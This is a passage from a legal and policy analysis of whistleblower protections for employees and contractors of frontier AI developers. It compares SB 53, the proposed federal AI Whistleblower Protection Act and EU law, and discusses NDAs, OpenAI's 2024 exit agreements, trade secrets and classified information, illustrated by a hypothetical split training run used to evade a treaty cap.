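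There was also a political reason. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious AI safety bill, in 2024. LawAI describes the early SB 53 as drafted to minimise controversy, and some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of it. Treaty negotiators may also have to choose between a narrow clause that governments will accept and a broad one that they will not.

### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AWPA), as introduced, would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. It would also protect reports of an "AI violation", which covers breaches of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. The term also includes any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security,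 without setting a minimum number of deaths.

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" worries the bill's supporters. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that this wording requires the employee to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could add a weak filter to a dangerous model, call that its response and argue that the employee had nothing to report.

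The bill softens this somewhat by covering conduct that the employee *reasonably believes* to be a violation, so she would have to show only that she had good reason to think the filter was inadequate. Timing could still be a problem, because an engineer who goes to the authorities on the day she discovers a danger may be reporting before any failure has occurred. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase.

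They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. As drafted, AWPA would not protect a Californian who told a federal agency that her employer had broken SB 53, unless the same conduct also broke federal law or involved an unaddressed danger.

Congress has not passed the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with co-sponsors from both parties. Its official record shows that it was introduced on 15 May 2025 and was referred to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill, has described it as stalled in committee.

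In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass AWPA in the Senate by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). That procedure avoids a full vote, but any single senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains about another bill. AWPA was still pending on 5 November.

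Two days earlier, voters had given Democrats majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill. The change of majority won't necessarily hurt it, since it had support from both parties.

### The EU's list of laws

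Article 2 of the EU Directive covers reports of breaches in ten areas of EU law, including financial services, product safety, transport, the environment, public health, consumer protection, and data and network security. It also covers breaches that harm the EU's budget or its internal market. The Directive does not protect reports on anything else, however serious, although member states may extend protection and several have.

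The Directive's list of covered areas of law did not include AI when it passed in 2019. Article 87 of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, extends the Directive to reports of infringements of that Act, and has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models had begun a year earlier. During that year, an engineer who reported a breach of them had to rely on another listed area, such as product safety, or on a broader national law. Some national laws also copy the Directive's list, and a court may hesitate to extend them to the AI Act until the legislature updates the text.

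The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package known as the Omnibus, which appears to leave Article 87 and its starting date unchanged. The Omnibus postpones the duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then companies cannot breach those duties, so employees would usually have no breach of them to report. The Omnibus does not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for a frontier AI treaty.

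Under Article 5 of the Directive, a breach includes conduct that complies with a listed rule but defeats its object or purpose. The Directive also covers reports about attempts to conceal a breach and about breaches that are very likely to happen. It does not cover reports about a danger that neither breaks a listed rule nor defeats the object or purpose of one.

### What the reporter has to believe

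SB 53, section 1102.5, New York's law and AWPA all apply the reasonable-belief test. According to Ganz and Koch, a belief passes if a reasonable person with similar expertise would have held it in equivalent circumstances. Because the test takes expertise into account, it can work against specialists. An office manager who misreads a safety evaluation may keep her protection where a researcher who made the same mistake would lose it.

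Luskin writes that SB 53 would require an employee to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, which she regards as a departure from standard whistleblower law. The operative text, which FindLaw also reproduces, requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. Her objection still has some force, because the employee's belief must cover every part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The employee needs a reason to think that a single incident, through one of the three pathways, could endanger more than 50 people or $1 billion of property, and few people who discover a problem will have worked all of that out.

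The EU Directive also protects people who are reasonably mistaken about the law. Article 6 requires reasonable grounds to believe both that the information was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope. An engineer who mistakenly thinks an AI Act duty already applies to her company keeps her protection if the mistake was understandable.

SB 53 uses a different test for its internal channel. Developers with revenue above $500 million must give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, and an employee may use it if she "believes in good faith" that the company is creating such a danger or breaking SB 53. Her belief must be honest but need not be well founded. The Act gives no reason for the difference, but the legislature likely chose a less demanding test for internal reports because a company can quickly investigate and dismiss an unfounded one, whereas a retaliation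 claim can end in a court order.

LawAI points out that an employee can use the company's own reporting channel exactly as the Act allows and still have no claim under SB 53's ban on retaliation. This can happen if she honestly reports a worry on weak grounds, someone breaks her anonymity, and her manager punishes her. A law could avoid this by requiring only good faith for reports that stay inside the company. According to LawAI, Illinois's general statute requires only a good-faith belief.

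### Who may report

For reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks a court could read this definition very broadly. Theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so everyone who works on information security is arguably responsible for the risk of one. A court could also limit the definition to the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Until a court decides, an employee may not know whether she is covered before she reports.

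Safety staff are likely to make the best-informed reports, which LawAI accepts as an advantage of the limit. But the person who sees the evidence may be a finance analyst with an unexplained invoice for computing time, or an engineer who keeps the data centre running. Either could report a breach of law under section 1102.5, but neither California provision would clearly protect them if they reported a danger that broke no law.

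SB 53 also requires the employer to be a frontier developer. In January 2026 LawAI identified only two companies publicly known to be above the $10^{26}$ threshold, OpenAI and xAI. The number has probably grown, but SB 53 still does not cover staff of companies that use or modify someone else's model without doing large-scale training of their own.

The exclusion of contractors is a larger gap. SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect only employees, but frontier developers often hire contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to LawAI, SB 53 as first introduced also covered contractors, so the omission looks deliberate.

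A contractor may be able to argue that she is legally an employee. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company shows, among other things, that the work lies outside its usual business. Testing AI models is almost certainly part of the usual business of a company that makes them. But the law has exemptions for professional services and contracts between businesses, and she would have to win this argument before a court considered her report.

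AWPA would cover current and former independent contractors, but it treats whoever pays a worker as the employer. This leaves out many outside evaluators. Gitau and colleagues describe researchers at independent organisations who test a model before release under an unpaid partnership with the developer. Such a researcher might learn that the developer had published only the favourable results. The bill's wording would seem to protect her if her own organisation dismissed her for reporting this, but it would not protect her if the developer cut off her access to its models or refused to work with her organisation again, because the developer had never paid her.

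Definitions of this kind have left whistleblowers unprotected before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported shareholder fraud. According to Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who helped write the provision, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it also covered employees of a listed company's contractors. Gitau and colleagues, who cite this history, propose that AWPA cover anyone a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

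Article 4 of the EU Directive already covers most of these people. It protects employees, civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, and volunteers and trainees, paid or unpaid. It also protects former staff, job applicants, and anyone working under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. Protection extends to people who help with the report and to colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for it. LawAI thinks protecting relatives matters in the San Francisco Bay Area because both partners in a couple there often work in AI.

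Article 4 also covers organisations that the reporter owns, works for or is connected with through work, and the Directive treats early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation. A small evaluation company that lost its main client because one of its testers reported a breach would therefore have its own claim.

Safety staff can have trouble getting protection even when they are clearly employees. Their job is to find and report risks, so the employer may argue that an alarming memo was routine work and not whistleblowing. An American appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 2001, holding that the Whistleblower Protection Act did not cover reports that federal employees made as part of their normal duties. Congress reversed that rule in 2012. Section 1102.5 now protects a disclosure whether or not making it is part of the job, but SB 53's own provision does not include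 this language. That provision protects almost exclusively people whose job is to deal with risk, so it would protect hardly anyone if a court accepted the employer's argument. Ganz and Koch recommend that AI laws settle the matter explicitly.

### A split training run

Suppose a treaty requires states to make developers declare every model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations in total. One member state's implementing law instead requires developers to declare each *training run* above $10^{26}$ operations. A company then splits the training of one model into two runs of $0.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations each, as in the earlier example, and declares nothing.

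A freelance tester paid monthly by the company finds the link in the model's records. She tells the national AI regulator, and the company ends her contract. Whether she is protected depends on which law applies.

SB 53 probably does not cover her, because she is not an employee. If a court decided that she was one, she would count as a covered employee, since her job is to assess the model. Her report would still have to be about something the Act protects. An undeclared training run is not in itself a catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not impose the treaty's duty to declare it. Her best hope would be to report a breach of the company's published framework, if it promised extra tests for models above a certain size and the company had skipped them. Splitting the training would not take the company out of the Act, because SB 53 counts later training towards a model's total.

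Under Section 1102.5, she again has to show that she is legally an employee. If she succeeds, the company will reply that neither run exceeded the limit in the implementing law, so there was no breach to report. She could answer that a reasonable person would have thought the split unlawful, and she might win, but she could not be sure of that in advance.

If Congress passed the AWPA, it would cover her as an independent contractor. It would not protect her against the developer if she worked for an outside testing organisation that the developer did not pay. Whether the split was illegal would again be in question, this time under federal law. The bill's protection for reports of danger would help her only if she also had evidence that the model was dangerous and that the company had not dealt with the danger properly.

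In an EU country, she would easily be among the people the EU Directive protects, whether she was a freelancer or employed by a testing firm. However, the subject of her report might not be covered. A national law that implements a treaty is not EU law, so her report would fall outside the Directive unless the EU itself had implemented the treaty through an act the Directive lists, or the member state protected reports more broadly.

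The AI Act gives her a partial way around this. It requires developers of general-purpose models to record the computing resources used in training, and documentation showing only half the total would break this requirement. The Act's separate duty to notify the European Commission would not help, because it applies from $10^{25}$ operations and each half of the training alone used eight times that many.

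If the treaty had obliged each state to protect reports of "violations of the implementing law or of the treaty", the company could not win by citing the words "training run" in the national statute, because the treaty counts the model's total. The tester would not have to show a danger to 50 people or an inadequate response. She could also make a protected report of a treaty violation during the months or years between ratification and the implementing law, provided the state had already passed the whistleblower law.

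In California, a whistleblower could still lose her case because she is a contractor. The treaty clause would have to specify who is protected as well as what they can report. It could, for example, cover anyone who learns of a violation through paid or unpaid work for a developer or for an organisation that tests its models. Article 4 of the EU Whistleblower Directive is an existing model.

The words "of the treaty" also create a difficulty. Treaties bind states, so a company could argue that it cannot violate one and that the tester had nothing to report. French law avoids this problem. Since 2022 it has protected reports of a violation of an international commitment that France has ratified or approved, or of an attempt to conceal such a violation, without specifying who must have committed it. A clause for an AI treaty could do the same, or it could refer to any activity that the treaty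 requires the state to prohibit or declare. It could also borrow the Directive's language about conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, which describes the split run well.

Companies could fairly object that diplomats often leave treaty language vague so that everyone can sign it, and that an employer would be held responsible for dismissing someone who read it differently from the government. The reasonable-belief standard partly addresses this, since it would not protect a far-fetched reading. A government could reduce the remaining uncertainty by publishing its own interpretation of the declaration rules. It would then be hard to call an employee who relied on that interpretation unreasonable, even if a court later took a different view.

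## Secrecy contracts, company equity and official secrets

A company can defeat a whistleblower law without dismissing anyone, because a contract can stop an employee from reporting. Technology companies usually require new staff to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal the company's information. Some have also asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise the company, even using only public facts.

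A ban on retaliation applies only after somebody has reported. Suppose the engineer who knows about the split training run checks her NDA before calling the regulator. It forbids her to give confidential information to any third party without written consent, and it has no exceptions, so she decides not to call. The company has neither dismissed nor threatened her, so she has nothing to sue over and no court will review the clause. LawAI points out that even firms with no wish to stop whistleblowers may adopt very broad NDAs to be safe, and that these still deter reports.

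AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar rights that vest (become the employee's property) over several years. If the company can cancel vested equity when a former employee breaks a promise of silence, she puts her savings at risk by reporting. An engineer with $2 million of vested equity and a one in ten chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $200,000, plus legal fees, and would usually gain nothing herself from making the report.

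### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI's paperwork gave it this kind of power for about five years. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the company's exit agreement in Vox. According to the passage Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

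Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left that spring. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and he said it made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied on X the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it, but said he had not known. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before.

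Documents that Vox published a few days later made these accounts harder to accept. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. Hasnain, a reader who collected extracts from the Vox story, quotes a termination letter, signed by Kwon, that gave staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit offer expired after only seven days.

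OpenAI then backed down, promising in a statement quoted by Windows Central that it would never take away vested equity, would drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit paperwork and would release former employees from existing ones. It did not release those whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them, and the NDAs stayed in force.

The exit agreement might well have failed in court. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A contributor to *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a company generally cannot impose new terms on people without giving them something new in return. The contributor had not seen the contracts or researched California law. But a departing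 researcher with a week to decide could not get a ruling in time, so signing was the safe choice.

The agreements also made public evidence harder to interpret. When Kokotajlo and twelve others published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, his one specific allegation was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain why the charges looked so thin. That is possible, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a signatory had nothing more to disclose or had agreed not to disclose it.

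Anthropic, like OpenAI, faced questions about its non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He did not deny that it had offered confidential ones, and he said that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so. He added that Anthropic would continue to honour its own obligations under these agreements.

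### The complaint to the SEC

In the summer of 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, alleges that OpenAI's non-disparagement terms had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. It also alleges that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, had to keep the agreements confidential, and had to give up the rewards that Congress created for people who report to the SEC.

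The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA and to fine the company for each improper contract. They also wanted OpenAI to tell all current and former employees that they had a right to report. That notice would have reached anyone still keeping quiet because of an old contract.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already changed its exit process, according to The Decoder. Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced AWPA, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 to ask how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it (Grassley, 2024). The answer would not have shown how many employees chose to stay silent. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson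 and colleagues, 2025), a paper from several groups that campaign for such protections.

The whistleblowers used securities law because no law dealt directly with dangerous AI. Wilson and colleagues explain that the whistleblowers argued that breaking public safety promises misled investors. On that theory, employees of a company that had made no such promises would have nothing to report, even if it developed a dangerous model.

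### What company policies promise now

OpenAI's current rules are far more open than its 2024 documents. In the Raising Concerns Policy it published in January, OpenAI (2026) lets staff report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first, and promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. The policy lists Congress, the SEC and the California Attorney General's hotline, which staff may use to report breaches of SB 53 or potentially catastrophic safety issues. This addresses a complaint from Wilson and colleagues, who found it unclear in 2025 whether OpenAI was promising not to punish outside reports or only not forbidding them, and whether Congress counted as an outside authority.

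The same policy lists "media leaks" among examples of misconduct that staff should report. Its appendix for the EU states that the law there may protect disclosure to the press in limited circumstances. In its announcement, OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures.

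Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, but it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, other misconduct fell under policies Anthropic had not made public. Anthropic posted an updated version of its whistleblowing policy in March 2026 with more reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries. In the October 2024 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. It rewrote the whole framework in February 2026, and a company can withdraw such a voluntary promise at any time.

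In December 2025, AIWI found that four of six major developers did not publish their whistleblowing policies: Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scored eight companies in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) on whether staff had clear information about outside channels and a right to use them directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored 10, Meta 5 and xAI 3. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0.

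These scores are based on documents and companies' own accounts, not on conduct. Anthropic had no public policy when the Future of Life Institute compiled them, so the institute gave it 0 for accessibility. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) shows that Anthropic supplied many of the details in a survey. A generous policy also does little for an employee who has read only her NDA, and AIWI's *AI Companies* warns that many staff do not know, understand or trust their company's policy.

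### Making the terms void

A legislature can let companies write their contracts as they like and tell courts to ignore terms that block protected reports. Article 24 of the EU Directive takes this approach. It requires member states to ensure that no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit a person's rights under the Directive. This covers agreements, signed before any dispute, to take claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

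Under Article 21, a person who reports in line with the Directive does not breach any restriction on disclosure, and incurs no liability, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal a breach. The word "necessary" limits what she can hand over. The engineer could give the regulator the records of the two training runs, but she would struggle to justify sending the company's whole code base. Article 21 also protects her from liability for how she obtained the information, unless she committed a separate crime to get it, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

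The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a similar rule. LawAI recommends its wording for AI laws and regards it as less controversial than an outright ban on the contracts. Companies would not have to rewrite old NDAs and would lose only terms they had no legitimate reason to enforce.

This approach works only for people who know about it. An employee who reads the contract but not the statute will think she must stay silent. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who had never heard of any government whistleblower channels and added, "I believe utilizing them would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed." This is one anonymous answer to a survey by a group that advocates for whistleblowers, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

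Research on other contracts suggests that workers may commonly be deterred by terms a court would not enforce. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 people in the US labour force to study non-compete agreements, which forbid workers to join a rival. Some states, including California, generally refuse to enforce them. Workers who had signed one were less likely to move to a competitor, whether or not their state would enforce it. Even where the agreement had no legal force, many gave it as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer, and workers who thought a lawsuit likely were more inclined to refuse. The survey could not rule out other differences between people who sign such agreements and people who don't, and reporting a danger is a different decision from changing jobs, but workers who wrongly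 believe a non-compete is enforceable could just as easily make the same mistake about an NDA.

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied NDAs more directly in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022). They examined laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. They compared reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate employers anonymously, before and after each law took effect and against reviews from other states. Workers in the three states posted more negative information once the laws applied, which suggests that broad NDAs had been suppressing some of it. The laws followed the #MeToo movement, which may itself have made workers more outspoken, although it affected other states too. The study also did not measure reports to regulators, which are much harder to make than anonymous reviews.

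### Banning the terms

Under an outright ban on contracts that impede reporting, a company breaks the law by using one, even if nobody tries to report. SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. It expressly covers enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC first used the rule against a company in 2015, when it fined the engineering firm KBR $130,000. KBR had required witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC fined KBR for the wording alone, although it knew of nobody the statement had stopped from reporting.

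In a later case that more closely resembles OpenAI's, the SEC fined the hedge fund D. E. Shaw $10 million in 2023. The fund had forbidden staff to share confidential information with outsiders, with no exception for the SEC, and had withheld departing employees' deferred compensation until they declared that they had filed no complaints with the government. The same month the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards. The rule therefore also covers companies that are not listed on a stock exchange. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities settled with the SEC for $18 million over agreements with clients.

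These sums are small for large companies, but findings are public and can lead other firms to check their own contracts. The rule's main limitation for AI is that it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. An NDA that lets staff talk to the SEC but forbids them to talk to an AI regulator would comply with the rule.

In California, section 1107.1(a), part of SB 53, bars frontier developers from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report about catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. Section 1107.1(b) also bars them from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting other violations of law. The section does not use the word "void", but a court would be unlikely to enforce a contract that the statute forbids. LawAI criticised an earlier draft for banning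 only rules, regulations and policies, which would probably have left out individual NDAs, and the legislature then added contracts.

The California ban still has gaps. It forbids contracts that "prevent" a report, while the SEC's rule forbids any action that "impedes" one. A developer could argue that a vaguely worded NDA does not prevent a report, since a court would read it as allowing lawful ones. The section sets no fine of its own. It also covers only reports to authorities or to people inside the company with the relevant responsibilities, so a lifelong ban on public criticism would be lawful under SB 53 if it contained an exception for protected reports.

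Section 1107.1 protects a covered *employee*, and OpenAI's 2024 letter gave people up to 60 days to sign. A developer could wait to get a worker's signature until she had left, then argue that the section did not protect her because she was no longer an employee when she signed. A treaty clause could prevent this by explicitly covering former staff and by forbidding companies to make pay or equity depend on silence about violations.

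State bills have taken both approaches. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) describes an Illinois bill that would forbid large developers to enforce agreements that block reports of critical AI risks, and a New York bill that would stop staff from waiving their whistleblower rights. Both were pending in August 2025. A law can easily do both. A ban lets a regulator punish a company before anyone has reported a risk, and a rule that voids the terms protects an employee whom the company sues anyway.

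### Telling staff their rights

Neither rule helps much if staff do not know about it, so some laws require employers to tell them. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must either keep a notice posted at work and send an equivalent one to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it. The duty does not cover contractors or former staff, although the 2024 dispute concerned people who were leaving.

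A notice in the contract itself might work better, because a worried employee is likely to read the contract. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires employers to mention its whistleblower protection in any contract about confidential information, including contracts with contractors and consultants. An employer that omits the notice can still sue the worker, but cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from them. A company that mainly wants its staff to stay silent may risk this mild penalty.

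A treaty could require every NDA, exit agreement and equity agreement to state in one plain sentence that nothing in it prevents a report to the competent authority. Companies would also have to send the sentence to everyone bound by an older agreement, similar to what OpenAI's whistleblowers requested in 2024. This would cost very little, and an inspector could check it by reading the standard contracts. No experiment has tested whether such a sentence would lead more AI employees to report.

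### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights, training methods and lists of suppliers can qualify. An employee who wrongfully reveals one can face a lawsuit or criminal charges even if she never signed an NDA, so a rule that covers only contracts does not fully protect her.

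The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives an employee immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she reveals a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She is also immune if she includes the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity does not cover giving the secret to a journalist or a competitor.

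This immunity covers violations of law but not dangers, so a tester who told the California Attorney General about a lawful but very dangerous model might be protected from dismissal under SB 53 and still have no clear immunity from a trade-secret claim. It also does not mention contracts, so the company could try to sue her for breaking her NDA. Reports to a treaty body raise a further problem, discussed in the section on international reports, because its officials are not federal, state or local officials.

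If a person meets the conditions of the EU Whistleblower Directive, Article 21 treats her disclosure of a trade secret as lawful under the EU's separate trade secrets law. This applies to reports to authorities and to publication in the limited cases the Directive protects.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have serious reasons to keep secrets. Someone who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and test results can contain the exact prompts that led a model to give useful instructions for a biological weapon. OpenAI justifies its ban on revealing trade secrets by citing the technology's implications for US national security. According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

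As with the limits on what may be reported, these are mainly reasons against publication, not against a confidential report to a cleared authority. Wilson and colleagues argue that a report often need not reveal a trade secret, because the finding that a model is dangerous may not be one, even if the testing method is. If the secret is needed as evidence, the employee can give it only to officials. Wilson and colleagues also know of few whistleblowers who have revealed trade secrets, but this is weak evidence about the AI industry, where such reports are new and often confidential.

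To report the split training run, the engineer might need to give the regulator only the two log entries and a cryptographic fingerprint of the saved model, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. If the fingerprint of the model at the end of the first run matched that of the model loaded at the start of the second, the regulator would have strong evidence that the company had continued training the same model. Nobody could reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint, and the log entries need not describe the training method.

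A report about biological weapons would be harder to handle because the evidence may itself be hazardous. An official might need to see the model's actual answers to judge whether they would work. The company's worry would then be reasonable, since governments also suffer leaks and break-ins. That risk is a better reason to limit who may receive the material than to stop the report. The next section covers how authorities should store it.

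Confidential reports also cannot always replace publicity. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal proposes whistleblower protection as a counterweight to trade secrecy in AI. She cites Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his NDA when he told the press that Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. His account set off federal inquiries. A law that protected only reports to authorities would not have protected him. But such a law would be much easier for governments with frontier developers to accept, and a report to the right authority may be enough for a treaty violation.

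### State secrets

A company owns its trade secrets, but a government decides what is classified, meaning officially secret on grounds such as national security. Revealing classified information to someone without clearance is usually a crime, and whistleblower laws rarely change that. A clause that overrides NDAs would therefore not help an engineer if her government had classified her evidence.

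The EU Directive does little to protect people who disclose classified information. Under Article 3, it does not affect EU or national law on protecting classified information, or member states' responsibility for national security. An engineer who gave classified training records to an AI regulator without clearance could face prosecution under national law, even if she reported a genuine breach of the AI Act. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so there might be no breach to report.

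French law protects people who report violations of international commitments. This protection would suit a frontier AI treaty well, but it does not cover defence secrets. If France classified a training project, an engineer who reported that it broke the treaty would not be protected.

The US government cannot classify a private company's research simply because it is important. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. Part of a developer's work could fall under the order through a defence contract, or through a joint test in which officials supplied secret information about weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information on the design of nuclear weapons is secret even if a private person worked it out. Congress could pass a similar law for the most capable AI models, which would cover whole companies.

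Suppose that a treaty caps the training of any one model, and a developer evades the cap by splitting a training run in two. The developer also signs a contract to adapt its next model for the military, and the government classifies the project, including the computing logs. The second half of the run now appears only in classified records. An engineer who wants to report it may hold a clearance, but the officials at the AI regulator do not, so she would commit a crime by showing them the logs. The company would not have to threaten her, and no rule about NDAs would help her. The government could classify the project for sound reasons, without intending to hide the violation.

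Since 1998, staff and contractors of US intelligence agencies have been able to report an "urgent concern" involving classified information to an inspector general and then, under set conditions, to the intelligence committees of Congress. In 2018, Congress extended the ban on reprisals against these whistleblowers to cover contractors' employees. The president, not the courts, enforces the ban, so it offers weak protection if the president dislikes the report. Still, the procedure shows that a state can protect both secrets and whistleblowers if the people who receive the reports are cleared to handle classified information.

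A treaty could require each state to do the same for AI. A clause might read: "No agreement and no classification of information shall prevent a person from reporting a suspected violation of this treaty to officials whom the state has designated and cleared to receive such reports." The clause could also require that anyone working on a classified AI project receive those officials' contact details along with the secrecy form. US law already requires federal employees' secrecy agreements to state that they do not override whistleblower rights.

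The clause could also forbid states to classify information to conceal a treaty violation. The US executive order on classification already forbids officials to classify information to hide violations of law or to prevent embarrassment. Employees would find such a rule difficult to enforce because they can rarely prove an improper motive. A provision covering specific facts would be more practical. For example, if the treaty requires a state to declare the size of each large training run, the state could agree not to use classification to withhold that figure from its own competent authority.

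Governments would probably resist a broader rule. Many see control over official secrets as part of their sovereignty, and EU member states kept that control when they agreed to the EU Directive. A clause that only asks governments to give a few officials security clearance also leaves them in control, but those officials would still work for the government that holds the secret. They could act if a company or a single ministry had hidden a violation from the rest of the state. If the head of government had approved the violation, there might be nobody willing to hear their findings.

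## Reporting channels and confidentiality

An engineer whose contract allows her to report still has to decide whom to tell, and her choice can determine whether anyone acts in time. Suppose she discovers, on the day the second run starts, that her company is splitting one model's training to stay under the treaty's cap, as in the earlier example. If it uses 25,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier, the second run of $0.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations will take

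$$\frac{0.8 \times 10^{26}}{25{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{14}} = 6.4 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 74 days. After that the company has its model, and an authority can punish the violation but can no longer prevent it.

### Inside the company

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to have a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reporting. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. LawAI regards this quarterly duty as the channel's most important feature, because the board hears about concerns directly and can see whether the channel works.

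If the engineer used this channel on the first day, her first update would be due about a month later. If the last quarterly report had just gone to the board, the directors might not learn of her concern for three months, by which time the run would be over. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could comply for a year by writing "still under review" every month.

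If a whistleblower accuses an officer or director, the company has no duty to share her report with that person. But the provision does not forbid a colleague from telling the chief executive that somebody has accused him.

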